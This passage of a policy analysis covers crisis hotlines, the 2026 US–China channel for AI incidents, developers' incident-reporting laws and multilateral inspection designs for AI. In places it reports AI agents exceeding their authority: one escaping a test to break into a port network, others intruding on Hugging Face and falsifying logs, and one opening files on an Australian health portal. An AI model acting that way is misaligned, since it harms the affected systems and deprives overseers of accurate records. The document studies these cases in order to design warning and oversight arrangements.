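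The seatbelt argument depends on how much behaviour changes. Suppose there are 20 dangerous encounters a year, each with a 1% chance of starting a serious clash. That means one clash every five years on average. A hotline that halves the chance per encounter would reduce that to one every ten years. But if the two sides then allow 40 encounters a year, the benefit disappears, and with more than 40, clashes become more frequent than they were without the hotline. Nobody has shown that American patrols increased because of a hotline, and Washington had other reasons for flying them.

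A government can also gain from refusing a call, because silence keeps its rival guessing about what it will do next. Chinese strategists write about crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage. Refusing a call is risky, though, because a rival that can't get an answer may prepare for the worst.

The reason for the unanswered calls could also be bureaucratic. In China's system, an official who speaks to a foreign government without instructions risks being accused of being under foreign influence, and the leadership may take days to agree on a position. If the obstacle is mostly bureaucratic, a text link might help. Christian Ruhl, a researcher on global risks whom Freeman and McFarland cite, suggests one with a button that lets a junior officer acknowledge a message without replying to it. The button would make no difference if Beijing stays silent on purpose. Freeman and McFarland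 believe both explanations play a part, and they advise Washington to keep talking but to stop counting on an answer in a crisis.

The available evidence is not enough to tell whether hotlines make crises safer. No government has published a full list of when it used one, and officials may prefer to declassify the successes. The Soviet Union is said to have used the hotline in December 1984 to warn Washington about a stray missile that seemed to be heading for Hamburg and came down in Finland, but the story appears to come from a British tabloid. The messages from the 1967 war are public, and most were attempts to manage the crisis, but nobody can say how the war would have gone without them.

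The crises since 1963 that did not end in nuclear war are only weak evidence that hotlines work. Suppose a crisis has a 2% chance of ending in nuclear war without a hotline and a 1% chance with one. Twenty crises in a row would pass without nuclear war 67% of the time with no hotline and 82% of the time with one. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that hotlines work this well or do nothing should move only from 50% to 55% confidence that they work this well after seeing all twenty pass. Even this increase is too large, because governments also tend to set up hotlines when their relations are improving, which would make their crises less dangerous anyway.

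War games could provide better evidence. Researchers could give hotlines to randomly chosen teams and compare how often teams with and without them escalate. Players don't face real danger, but researchers could at least repeat the same crisis with and without a hotline.

### When a message is believable

A government can lie over a hotline as easily as through an ambassador. A message is believable when an honest sender would be much more likely to send it than a dishonest one.

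India's stray missile of 2022 can illustrate this, with invented numbers. Suppose that Pakistani officers at first think an accident and an attack equally likely, and then India tells them over a hotline that it was an accident. Perhaps 95% of governments would say this after a real accident, but so would perhaps 90% of governments that had attacked and wanted to delay the response. The message should raise the officers' belief in an accident only from 50% to 51%.

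Suppose India also sends the missile's technical data and moves the rest of that unit's launchers out of firing position, in view of Pakistani satellites. If 80% of governments would do this after an accident and only 10% after a deliberate attack, the officers' belief in an accident should rise to 89%. Sending the data would weaken India's military position because the data would help Pakistan shoot down the next missile. Pakistan can also check the data against its own radar records. Moving the launchers makes a second strike harder, so an attacker would be reluctant to do it.

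In 1967, Kosygin had other information about the fighting in Syria and complained to Johnson that the American account was wrong. He then had less reason to believe Johnson's next messages. In early 2022, after President Putin announced a higher state of readiness for Russia's nuclear forces, the United States postponed a missile test and left its own alert level unchanged. Moscow could observe the postponement without trusting an American promise.

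A hotline alone therefore can't verify compliance with an agreement. The coding tapes of 1963 could show who had sent a message, but not whether it was true. A country hiding some of its missiles could still send accurate notices about the rest, on time and in the correct format. The notices, like a declared list of chips, help verification only if satellites or inspectors can check them. Rose Gottemoeller, a former US under secretary of state for arms control, told Hammer that the United States had lost something when Russia's notices stopped, but had never depended on them alone to track Russia's nuclear forces.

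An unanswered call is also poor evidence of a violation. China has failed to respond in so many other crises that when it refused Austin's call about the balloon, U.S. officials could infer almost nothing about what the balloon had been doing.

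## The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, although Beijing had refused or ignored several American calls on their existing lines. By early December neither government had published rules for the new channel or announced that it was working.

### Two versions of one agreement

Before 2026 the two governments had held only one official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. It produced no concrete cooperation, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame mismatched delegations, with political officials on one side and technical officials on the other. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental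 dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought meetings could begin within four to eight weeks, according to Quartz (2026), but they began after about four months.

The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) on 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. China's State Council published its own text the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

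| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

A meeting in October would have fit the White House's wording but not China's. More importantly, the two governments agreed only to establish the channel, and neither gave a date.

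The White House said the two leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), though the Chinese text still uses "AI". The difference is harmless as long as both names cover the same systems, but it could cause trouble if a government later argued that a misbehaving customer-service agent was not advanced enough to count as super intelligence.

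Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, lead the dialogue as part of their trade talks. China's commerce ministry counts a September session as the first, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. But the US administration described the November talks as the first, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

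Putting AI under the trade talks assigns it to two senior officials who already know each other and report to their countries' leaders. It also exposes the AI talks to disputes over tariffs and chips. MacCarthy and Schonander advise keeping export controls out of the talks. But on 16 November the United States tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, and Bessent's department had helped write the new rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

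Bessent gave a few more details in a speech on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment in command. He described the channel as a direct way for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents, and said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He didn't say when the channel would open.

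### What came out of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more communication on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. The Chinese account does not mention the incident channel or a session of the AI dialogue. The White House had not released its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared shortly after the meeting.

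American officials claimed more in interviews. Bessent disclosed the presidents' understanding on military AI to CNBC on 20 November, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement after the talks mentioned it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought guardrails on AI would be good "at least on a minimal basis" (translated here from HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ: Μιλήσαμε με τον Σι για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*). Asked what that meant, he said they had not gone into definitions. A stronger source is his White House briefing on 20 November, where he told reporters that the two of them would "do some joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) adds that he gave no content, timetable or method,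 so there is nothing yet to comply with. Trump certainly announced joint guardrails, but the evidence that Xi agreed to any is Trump's word.

As of early December, no public report shows that the promised November session took place. It may have happened quietly, since Bessent was in Shenzhen and could have discussed AI with Chinese officials there. Either government could also count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. But analysts had set a modest standard for November, such as swapping information about recent incidents, and neither government has claimed to have met even that. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

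### What the governments have not defined

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement named the channel's staff or explained what would happen after an alert. Nothing published since has filled those gaps. Older arrangements settled most of the same questions in writing.

| Question | Public position on the AI channel | How an older arrangement handled it |
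|---|---|---|
| What triggers a warning? | "Serious incidents", undefined | New START specified what each notice had to contain |
| Who is on duty? | Not stated | Watch officers staff the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers day and night |
| How fast must a warning go out? | Promptly, with no time limit | Sinai observers report within 24 hours of a check |
| Who may see or publish it? | Not stated | US and Soviet commissioners needed each other's consent to publish |
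| What must companies do? | Not stated | No real precedent |
| What happens afterwards? | Not stated | US and Soviet admirals reviewed incidents at sea once a year |

Companies' duties to report AI incidents to their governments have no real precedent. Cold War governments warned each other about their own missiles, ships and exercises, and they did not need a law to learn what their own militaries had done. In an AI incident, the company that runs the system usually has the facts, and the government has to get them from the company.

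### From the developer to the other capital

The first section described a hypothetical case in which an American company's AI agent escapes a test and breaks into a Chinese port's network. The company has to notice the break-in before Beijing can receive a useful warning. It may see odd network traffic, or an engineer may read the agent's records. Detection can fail if the agent hides what it did, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July tried to do by falsifying logs.

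The company then has to tell its government. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such a requirement, an executive who fears a lawsuit or a fall in the share price may wait for more facts.

Next, an official has to decide whether the incident is serious enough to tell a rival about. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The port case meets Triolo's standard as soon as the agent gains access, but it doesn't meet Chan's until the cranes stop, when a warning is much less useful.

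Officers could get round this by sending two kinds of message: a routine notice for any unauthorised access, perhaps in a daily batch, and an urgent one when an intrusion might cause damage. The routine notices would give both sides practice with the system. If an incident involved nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, it should go quickly to the leaders, as Melanie Sisson of Brookings recommends.

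An urgent message about the port should give the times of the intrusion, the network addresses the agent used, how it got in, whether it is still active and how to block it. The port's engineers can act on that within minutes, without knowing how the model works or what the company was testing.

Beijing acknowledges the message immediately, so Washington knows someone has received it. Beijing then sends a fuller answer so the company can learn whether the block worked, which the company can't see from outside the port's network. This answer may take much longer, because Chinese officials often need instructions before they speak to a foreign government.

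A few weeks later, engineers from both sides could compare records. The port's logs would be especially valuable because the American company doesn't control them. If the times and addresses in the warning match the logs, Beijing has some evidence that the American account was accurate. If the logs show that the agent spent two days copying cargo files and the warning didn't mention it, Beijing has evidence that the account was inaccurate.

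The victim can also notice an incident before the developer does. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in before OpenAI had detected suspicious activity from the attack. If the Chinese port notices the intruder first, Beijing should be able to ask Washington whether it came from an American developer. To answer, American officials would need a list of contacts at every frontier developer and the legal power to demand a quick response.

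### Eighty-four days in Australia

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August. The Australian government was not informed until 10 September, 84 days after the agent got in.

Between 44 and 74 of those days passed before OpenAI knew about the access, depending on when in August it found out. The Australian government found out 10 to 40 days after that. The table shows how much earlier the government would have heard under different rules, assuming no government knew before 10 September.

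| Change | If OpenAI found out on 1 August | If OpenAI found out on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 September | 10 September |
| An instant line between capitals | 10 September | 10 September |
| Developer reports within 15 days of discovery | 16 August | 10 September, already within the limit |
| Developer reports within 72 hours of discovery | 4 August | 3 September |
| Developer detects the access within a week and reports within 72 hours | 28 June | 28 June |

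The instant line saves no time. The United States and Australia are close allies whose officials can already telephone each other at any hour, but this did not help while OpenAI was unaware of the access. A reporting deadline shortens the delay somewhat, but only better detection cuts it from months to days.

If the portal had been Chinese, investigators in Beijing might have found the access in their own logs in July and traced it to an American company. They would then have had weeks to develop a theory that American spies were responsible, and a call in September saying it was an accident would have looked like an excuse made after being caught. A warning is much easier to believe if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything, because a deliberate intruder would gain more by keeping quiet.

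### Who must report, and how fast

The laws that could move a report from a company to a government differ a good deal.

| Rules | Who reports to whom | What they must report | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | "Critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
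| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, to a state office | Safety incidents | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of the most capable models, to the Commission's AI Office | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the voluntary code, depending on the harm |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules, since November 2025 | Network operators, to the cyberspace authorities or police | Harm to networks or data above a set severity, whatever the cause | 4 hours for most operators; 1 hour for critical infrastructure |

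China has the shortest reporting deadlines, but it designed them mainly for organisations dealing with incidents on their own networks. A Chinese port would have to report an intrusion quickly, but the rules do not clearly require a Chinese AI company to report that its agent has broken into a port in California.

SB 53 puts the reporting duty on the developer, which is right for this purpose, but most of its definition of a critical safety incident involves death, injury or catastrophic risk. One part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent opening files on a foreign health portal would probably not meet the definition. The EU code covers damage to critical infrastructure and serious cybersecurity breaches, but European officials are not party to the US–China channel and have no duty to report anything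 through it.

American reports also go to state officials in Sacramento rather than to the officers in Washington who staff the channel. Those officials may forward a report to the federal government, but SB 53 sets no deadline for doing so. A company could fully meet its legal duty without the officers in Washington knowing about the incident.

All the fixed time limits for developers' reports start when the company discovers or confirms the incident, so a company that monitors its agents poorly can take months to discover one and still report on time. To support the channel, each country would need to require developers to keep complete records of what their agents do on outside networks and check them within a set period, perhaps a week. Developers would report any unauthorised access abroad directly to the channel's staff. A company that reports its own agent may be confessing to a computer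 crime, so the rule would work better if prompt reports earned some protection from penalties. That protection should not cover a company that ignored earlier warnings.

### Proposals for a standing dialogue

Godek and Elmgren want to attach the channel to a permanent forum, which they call the AI Risk and Incident Dialogue. It would have four jobs:

1. agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents
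2. share information routinely on risks, incidents and domestic rules
3. set procedures for notifying each other
4. consult and review after an incident

A coordinating group led by appointed representatives would oversee smaller groups of technical officials, cybersecurity staff and people from industry, on the civilian and military sides. Existing defence channels would handle physical incidents involving military AI, such as a collision with an autonomous drone. The two governments would introduce these arrangements in phases.

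The proposal answers most of the questions the September texts left open. Bringing in industry is particularly sensible because company engineers will be reading the logs. However, Godek and Elmgren borrow much of the design from the US–China maritime talks, which China has cancelled in protest over other matters. Agreeing on a full set of definitions could also take years. The governments could start sooner with a short provisional list of incidents, such as intrusions by an agent into a hospital, port, power grid or government network, and add to it as cases come up.

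MacCarthy and Schonander prefer a more modest approach, in which the two countries exchange technical practices without negotiating commitments. They would limit the exchange to shared risks such as cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, and have each delegation include both senior officials and technical experts. Governments could start next month, and the exchange might build some trust. But it would not create a duty to warn, which has to be negotiated, or a way to reach Beijing at any hour in an emergency.

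Kelly, Mishra and Murphy recommend routine contact, which would address a different weakness, because regular test messages show whether anyone is listening. The Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, has concentrated on the equipment. Its CATALINK network is meant to work when ordinary links fail. This matters for AI because a serious cyber incident might disable the networks that an email warning would need.

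Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the US–China relationship allows, according to VOA. If he is right, the full dialogue is out of reach for now. A short list of triggers and two duty officers would still be a large improvement on the present arrangement and cost very little.

### Attribution and false warnings

A warning helps only if the sender knows whose system caused the incident. A company can check whether an agent ran on its own computers under its own instructions, but it can't do this for an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run. Bessent has complained of "dangerous" Chinese AI models being used in cyberattacks, but a criminal in a third country could run a downloaded Chinese model without any Chinese company knowing. It would make sense to require warnings only about systems that a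 company operates itself. The channel could carry requests for help with attacks that use downloaded models.

Sisson distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The victim often can't tell at first which has happened. The Center for International Security and Strategy, at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that governments that already distrust each other could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. Governments can use the channel to share some of the missing evidence, but one could abuse it by launching an attack and reporting it as an accident.

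Comparing logs would make that lie riskier, and keeping a tally of past incidents would help too. One stray agent in a Chinese port is a believable accident. But if five agents from the same company stray within a year and all end up in shipyards that build warships, Beijing should stop believing they are accidents, even if Washington warns it promptly each time.

Honest senders will also raise some false alarms. Let p be the chance that a suspected intrusion is real, H the damage that an early warning would prevent, and C the cost to the port of checking its systems, which it pays either way. The warning is worth sending if

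p > C/H

If checking costs $2 million and a warning would prevent $100 million of damage, the company should warn the port whenever the chance of a real intrusion is above 2%. A warning should therefore give a rough probability, and the sender should update it as more facts come in.

The two governments may not warn each other early, because Washington would bear the embarrassment of a warning that benefited a Chinese port. An American official who considers only American interests would wait until the intrusion was almost certain, or say nothing. Reciprocity gives both governments a reason to send warnings earlier, since each will sometimes be the victim and a government that never sends warnings can't expect to receive many.

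### What a warning gives away

A rival that receives a detailed notice learns that a particular method of entry works, and its hackers could try the same method elsewhere. The notice may also reveal how closely the company watches its agents. The reply also shows whether the port's defenders had already spotted the intruder. According to Triolo, an incident channel could stay useful during periods of high tension, but it will last only if both sides can protect sensitive information.

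The two governments could limit what they disclose by using a fixed form with fields for times, addresses and blocking instructions, but not for the agent's reasoning, the model's design or the purpose of the test. If the agent used an unknown flaw in widely used software, the sender could ask the software's maker to prepare a fix before describing the flaw to anyone else. If a fix would take weeks and the port had only hours to act, the sender could tell the port which system to disconnect without saying why.

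A receiving government should also promise not to use a notice as grounds for sanctions or criminal charges against the company that reported the incident. It could still prosecute on evidence it gathered itself. Without a promise like this, company lawyers will write the notices, and engineers will learn very little from them.

### Reservations in Washington and Beijing

Some Americans worry that any cooperation will help China catch up in AI. McGuire says China trails the United States but is close enough to believe it can close the gap, which complicates any talks. The worry about helping China is a good reason to keep model designs and training methods out of the dialogue. It is a weaker objection to the incident channel, because a list of network addresses would not help anyone train a better model.

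Trump's dislike of regulation is harder to get around. Before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and he has since rejected "any form of globalist regulation". The channel itself doesn't restrict any model, but it depends on companies reporting their incidents, and a legal duty to report is a regulation, even if American officials write it and only they enforce it. Trump's announcement of joint guardrails in November suggests his position may be softening, though he has not proposed a reporting law.

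Chinese leaders have long suspected that hotlines encourage American recklessness. They might worry that an AI hotline would lead American companies to test dangerous agents more freely because a quick apology would be available. Publishing the number of incidents, without details, would let both sides see whether this was happening. A stronger Chinese complaint is that the United States asks for cooperation on safety while cutting off China's access to chips. The United States can answer that warnings about a runaway agent protect Chinese hospitals whatever happens to the chip trade. China may accept that argument in calm times and still suspend the talks when it wants to protest.

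Beijing also wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. This need not be an obstacle to a US–China channel, because a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman has called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for global governance, according to Yeni Şafak.

Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two countries should cooperate on practical matters while they compete. One practical obstacle is deciding who in China should receive a warning. Quartz reported in the summer that Beijing would need about a month of internal consultations to decide which ministries should attend the talks. Trade officials now handle the dialogue, while Chinese network operators report incidents to the cyberspace regulator. An American warning sent to a trade negotiator could fail to reach the right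 officials, as Norway's notice of a rocket launch did in Moscow in 1995.

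## Running observers and hotlines with many parties

An incident channel between the United States and China leaves out every other country that hosts large data centres or might suffer an AI accident. Including them changes who inspects, how easily one member can block a decision, and how many people learn each country's secrets.

### Who inspects under 33 treaties

The best figures come from a database of arms-control agreements since 1817, which researchers at Uppsala University in Sweden built and describe in the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. It holds 128 agreements (Alva Myrdal Centre, 2026), but only about a quarter of them are relevant here. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari analysed 99 mechanisms for verifying compliance in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. The parties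 inspected each other in 95% of the bilateral mechanisms. Institutions did the inspecting in 4.9% of the bilateral mechanisms and 47.4% of the multilateral ones.

A second team, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, published enough detail to recover the counts.

| | Party-on-party | Institution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral | 58 | 3 | 61 |
| Multilateral | 20 | 18 | 38 |

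So even multilateral treaties left inspection to the parties slightly more than half the time. Of the 18 institutional mechanisms, ten belonged to bodies that the treaty created and eight to bodies that already existed.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues have a sensible explanation for the pattern. Two governments can organise mutual inspections, but a hundred would struggle to, and a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. They also found that institutions used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight or nine times as often as the parties did when they inspected each other.

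The numbers are not very reliable, though. The 99 mechanisms amount to far fewer than 99 independent cases, because each treaty contributes about three on average. Both teams worked at the same two-day event in April 2026, and they disagree on whether the mechanisms come from 33 agreements or 31. The coding may also have gaps. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is multilateral and contains a promise not to interfere with national technical means, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues say every such promise comes from a bilateral treaty.

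A bigger limitation is that the database records the terms of agreements but not the results of inspections. Chennery and colleagues count 13 mechanisms for challenge verification, nine of them run by institutions, and take this as a sign that institutional credibility matters in hostile situations. They may be right, but a written right to inspect is not evidence that inspections caught violations. The treaties also cover different weapons and rivalries, so nobody can tell from these counts whether institutions inspect better than governments or whether large groups have few other options.

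*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensive their verification was, using features such as depth of access and whether inspections start automatically. Multilateral treaties scored lower, even for equally dangerous weapons. The team chose the weights, and different weights can change the ranking. The four highest scorers were START I, New START, the INF Treaty and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Several powers negotiated the Iran deal, but its inspections covered only one country.

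All four of those agreements have expired or collapsed. The Biological Weapons Convention, which scored 18.82 against 58.69 for START I, is still in force. Intensive verification evidently isn't enough by itself to make a treaty last.

The teams also draw different lessons for AI from the same data. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new international inspectorate because they think bilateral exchanges won't be enough. Chennery and colleagues would start with each government overseeing its own laboratories and lay the groundwork for an international body over a longer period.

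### More links and more vetoes

Linking every pair of parties directly takes n(n − 1)/2 lines for n parties, while linking each party to a central hub takes n. A veto also becomes more likely as parties are added. If each party has an independent 5% chance of blocking a decision that requires unanimity, the chance that at least one blocks it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Parties | Separate lines | Lines to a hub | Chance that someone blocks |
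|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 10% |
| 9 | 36 | 9 | 37% |
| 20 | 190 | 20 | 64% |
| 57 | 1,596 | 57 | 95% |

If parties inspect each other, the number of inspection relationships grows even faster than the number of hotlines, because each pair needs inspectors going both ways. Twenty parties would have 380 such relationships, and each party would have to receive teams from 19 countries.

It is very unrealistic to assume that members decide independently. If each of the OSCE's 57 members had independently had a 5% chance of objecting, they would have had about a one in twenty chance of agreeing to each extension of their mission in Ukraine, yet they kept it going for eight years before Russia refused to extend it. Most governments have no quarrel with a given mission, and many vote with their allies. If the 57 behaved like four blocs, each with a 5% chance of objecting, the chance of a veto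 would be 19%.

But the independent model is too optimistic for the most important decisions. A government that is hiding a violation will almost always veto an inspection of its own territory. Unanimity therefore works reasonably well for budgets and routine renewals but fails for challenge inspections, however many members there are.

### How existing bodies decide

Negotiators have found several ways to stop one member from blocking everyone else.

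| Arrangement | Who can trigger action | Who can block it | Who sees the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Agency staff | A majority of the board, or the host by refusing entry | Agency staff; the board receives reports |
| Chemical weapons body (OPCW), challenge inspections | Any member | 31 of the 41 council members, within 12 hours | The inspectors; all members receive the final report |
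| Nuclear test-ban organisation (CTBTO) | Sensors run constantly; any member could request an inspection | 22 of the 51 council members, by withholding their votes | All member states receive the sensor data |
| CATALINK, a proposed hotline | Any leader who has exchanged keys with the recipient | The recipient, by not answering | Only the recipients the sender chooses |

The IAEA avoids most votes by giving its staff standing permission to inspect. Its 35-member board decides most questions by majority, so Iran could not block the vote against it. But *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) points out that when the board refers a case to the Security Council, states with a veto there, which include the United States and China, can shield themselves or their allies.

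Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote within 12 hours to reject the request as frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in that decision. The test-ban treaty instead requires 30 of 51 council members to approve an inspection. An evenly split council would therefore block an inspection under the test-ban treaty but not under the chemical convention. The chemical rule also counts an abstention in favour of the inspection, which is useful when many governments would rather not take sides.

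Despite this generous rule, no member demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. The threat of inspection may have deterred violations, but that can't be the whole explanation, because members have openly accused each other of using chemical weapons. After the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, Britain asked the OPCW to confirm the identity of the poison used in England but did not demand an inspection in Russia.

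Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to use challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspect. A larger membership probably makes this worse. If exposing a violation were worth $100 million to each of 20 members but cost the accuser $150 million in trade with the accused, the group would gain far more than it lost, yet no member would gain by being the accuser. With only two parties, the victim has more at stake and can't wait for somebody else to complain.

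The **test-ban organisation** can detect tests despite states' reluctance to accuse one another, because its sensors operate without an accusation. Its network of 337 stations and laboratories monitors for explosions and samples the air for radioactive particles. Every member receives the data and judges for itself whether an event was a nuclear test. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, although North Korea never signed the treaty. On-site inspections are unavailable because the treaty has not entered into force. Nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so, including the United States and China.

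### A hotline for nine countries

Existing crisis lines join pairs of countries, but a nuclear crisis today could easily involve three or more. CATALINK is meant to fill that gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK* describes a simple device that each leader would use to send text messages, and a second component that would route them over whatever network still worked. If ordinary networks failed, messages could travel over a jointly owned mesh of radio and other links, in which each station relays them to the next.

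Governments that share a network will worry about who can read their messages. To address this, CATALINK would require them to exchange encryption keys in person before they can communicate. The sender picks one or several recipients, and nobody else can read the message. Governments would also build their own devices from a public design, using suppliers they trust.

A shared network removes the need for a separate line between every two states, but each pair would still have to cooperate. For the nine nuclear-armed states to reach one another privately, officials would need to arrange 36 exchanges of keys, one for each pair. India and Pakistan would have to meet, and so would Israel and North Korea. Members would also have to agree on how to maintain and upgrade the network, so a government could delay a repair even if it never refused a call.

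CATALINK is still a design, supported by the Swiss and German governments. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The CATALINK Brief* says a global hotline would need most, and ideally all, nuclear-armed states to take part. The designers think a smaller group would also benefit. That seems right, because two members could use the hotline in a crisis even if the other seven nuclear-armed states never joined.

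A hotline with many parties is useful in AI incidents because one message can reach several victims. If an AI agent broke into hospitals in eight countries, one government could send all eight the same network addresses and blocking instructions at once. It should not wait for everyone to reply before acting, because if each recipient had an independent 80% chance of answering within an hour, all eight would do so only 17% of the time.

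### Two versions of a treaty on superintelligence

The most detailed proposals for an AI inspectorate come from MIRI, which wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI capable of destroying humanity. MIRI's two drafts handle power very differently, so they are useful even to readers who don't share that aim. The earlier draft is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The later one is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

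| | Earlier draft treaty | Later US–China agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China, with room to add others |
| Who can request a challenge inspection | Any party | Any party |
| Who must approve it | A majority of the council | Every council member |
| Vetoes over the technical staff | None | Each council member has one |
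| Who sees details of declared training runs | The agency, which tells the parties only if it finds a violation | The technical staff, the United States and China |

Under both drafts, the host must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's call and can receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors, ideally from lists agreed in advance.

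Under the later agreement, the United States could veto a challenge inspection of an American laboratory, and China could do the same for a Chinese one, so in practice the two powers would use such inspections on everyone else. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by letting both countries run their own verification, giving them all the data the technical staff receive, and requiring inspectors from both to approve every medium-sized training run in person. These measures may satisfy Washington and Beijing about each other's declared sites, but they do little about an undeclared site inside either country.

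The earlier draft is better in theory because eight votes out of 15 would be enough to send inspectors anywhere. But the United States and China would have to accept that eight other governments could open their most sensitive laboratories to inspection. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that powerful states will join only if an agreement serves their security and economic interests. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, may not join without a veto.

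The later agreement also burdens third countries. A French company planning a medium-sized run would have to submit its training code and data to the technical staff, who would pass them to the governments of its largest competitors.

### An inspectorate with three layers

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a three-layer system that combines features of the chemical weapons and test-ban bodies. In the first layer, a global network would monitor electricity use, chip exports, patterns in cloud computing and data that companies volunteer. In the second, inspectors would visit the largest facilities on a regular schedule, and others after an anomaly or a member's request. In the third, unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge right, so that no government has to accuse another.

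Automatic triggers would deal with the problem that left the chemical rule unused, but they depend on good data. North Korea couldn't stop instruments in other countries from detecting the seismic waves of an underground explosion, but AI produces no comparable signal. A government can withhold electricity records and tell a cloud company what to report. Satellite images and chip sales data would provide some independent evidence.

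False alarms would also take up a lot of inspectors' time. Suppose the network watches 500 data centres and each has a 1% chance of a false anomaly in any week. That produces about 260 false alarms a year. If each led to a visit by ten inspectors that took two weeks, including travel and the report, the visits would take 5,200 weeks of work. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, who together could work perhaps 4,600 weeks a year, so an inspectorate of that size couldn't keep up even if it did nothing else. Staff should therefore first ask the host for an explanation and a few records, and send a team automatically only if the answer fails a check or doesn't come within a few days.

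The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection procedures from 1997 still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change every six to 24 months. Both MIRI drafts address this by letting the head of the technical staff change a compute threshold immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. This power could cripple a company before anyone reviewed the decision, so a council would probably want to limit how often the head of the technical staff could use it.

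### Proposals for an international AI agency

Other proposals would build an agency from national regulators. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that cooperation among government AI safety institutes could grow into an International AI Agency. The agency would first run evaluations, then develop safeguards, and only later trial data centre inspections. A companion agreement would let countries import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their AI regulation.

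This gives most countries a strong reason to accept inspectors, because many steps in making advanced chips depend on only a few companies. The incentive is weakest for the United States, which largely decides who may buy the best chips, and for China, which already faces restrictions on them and is building its own industry.

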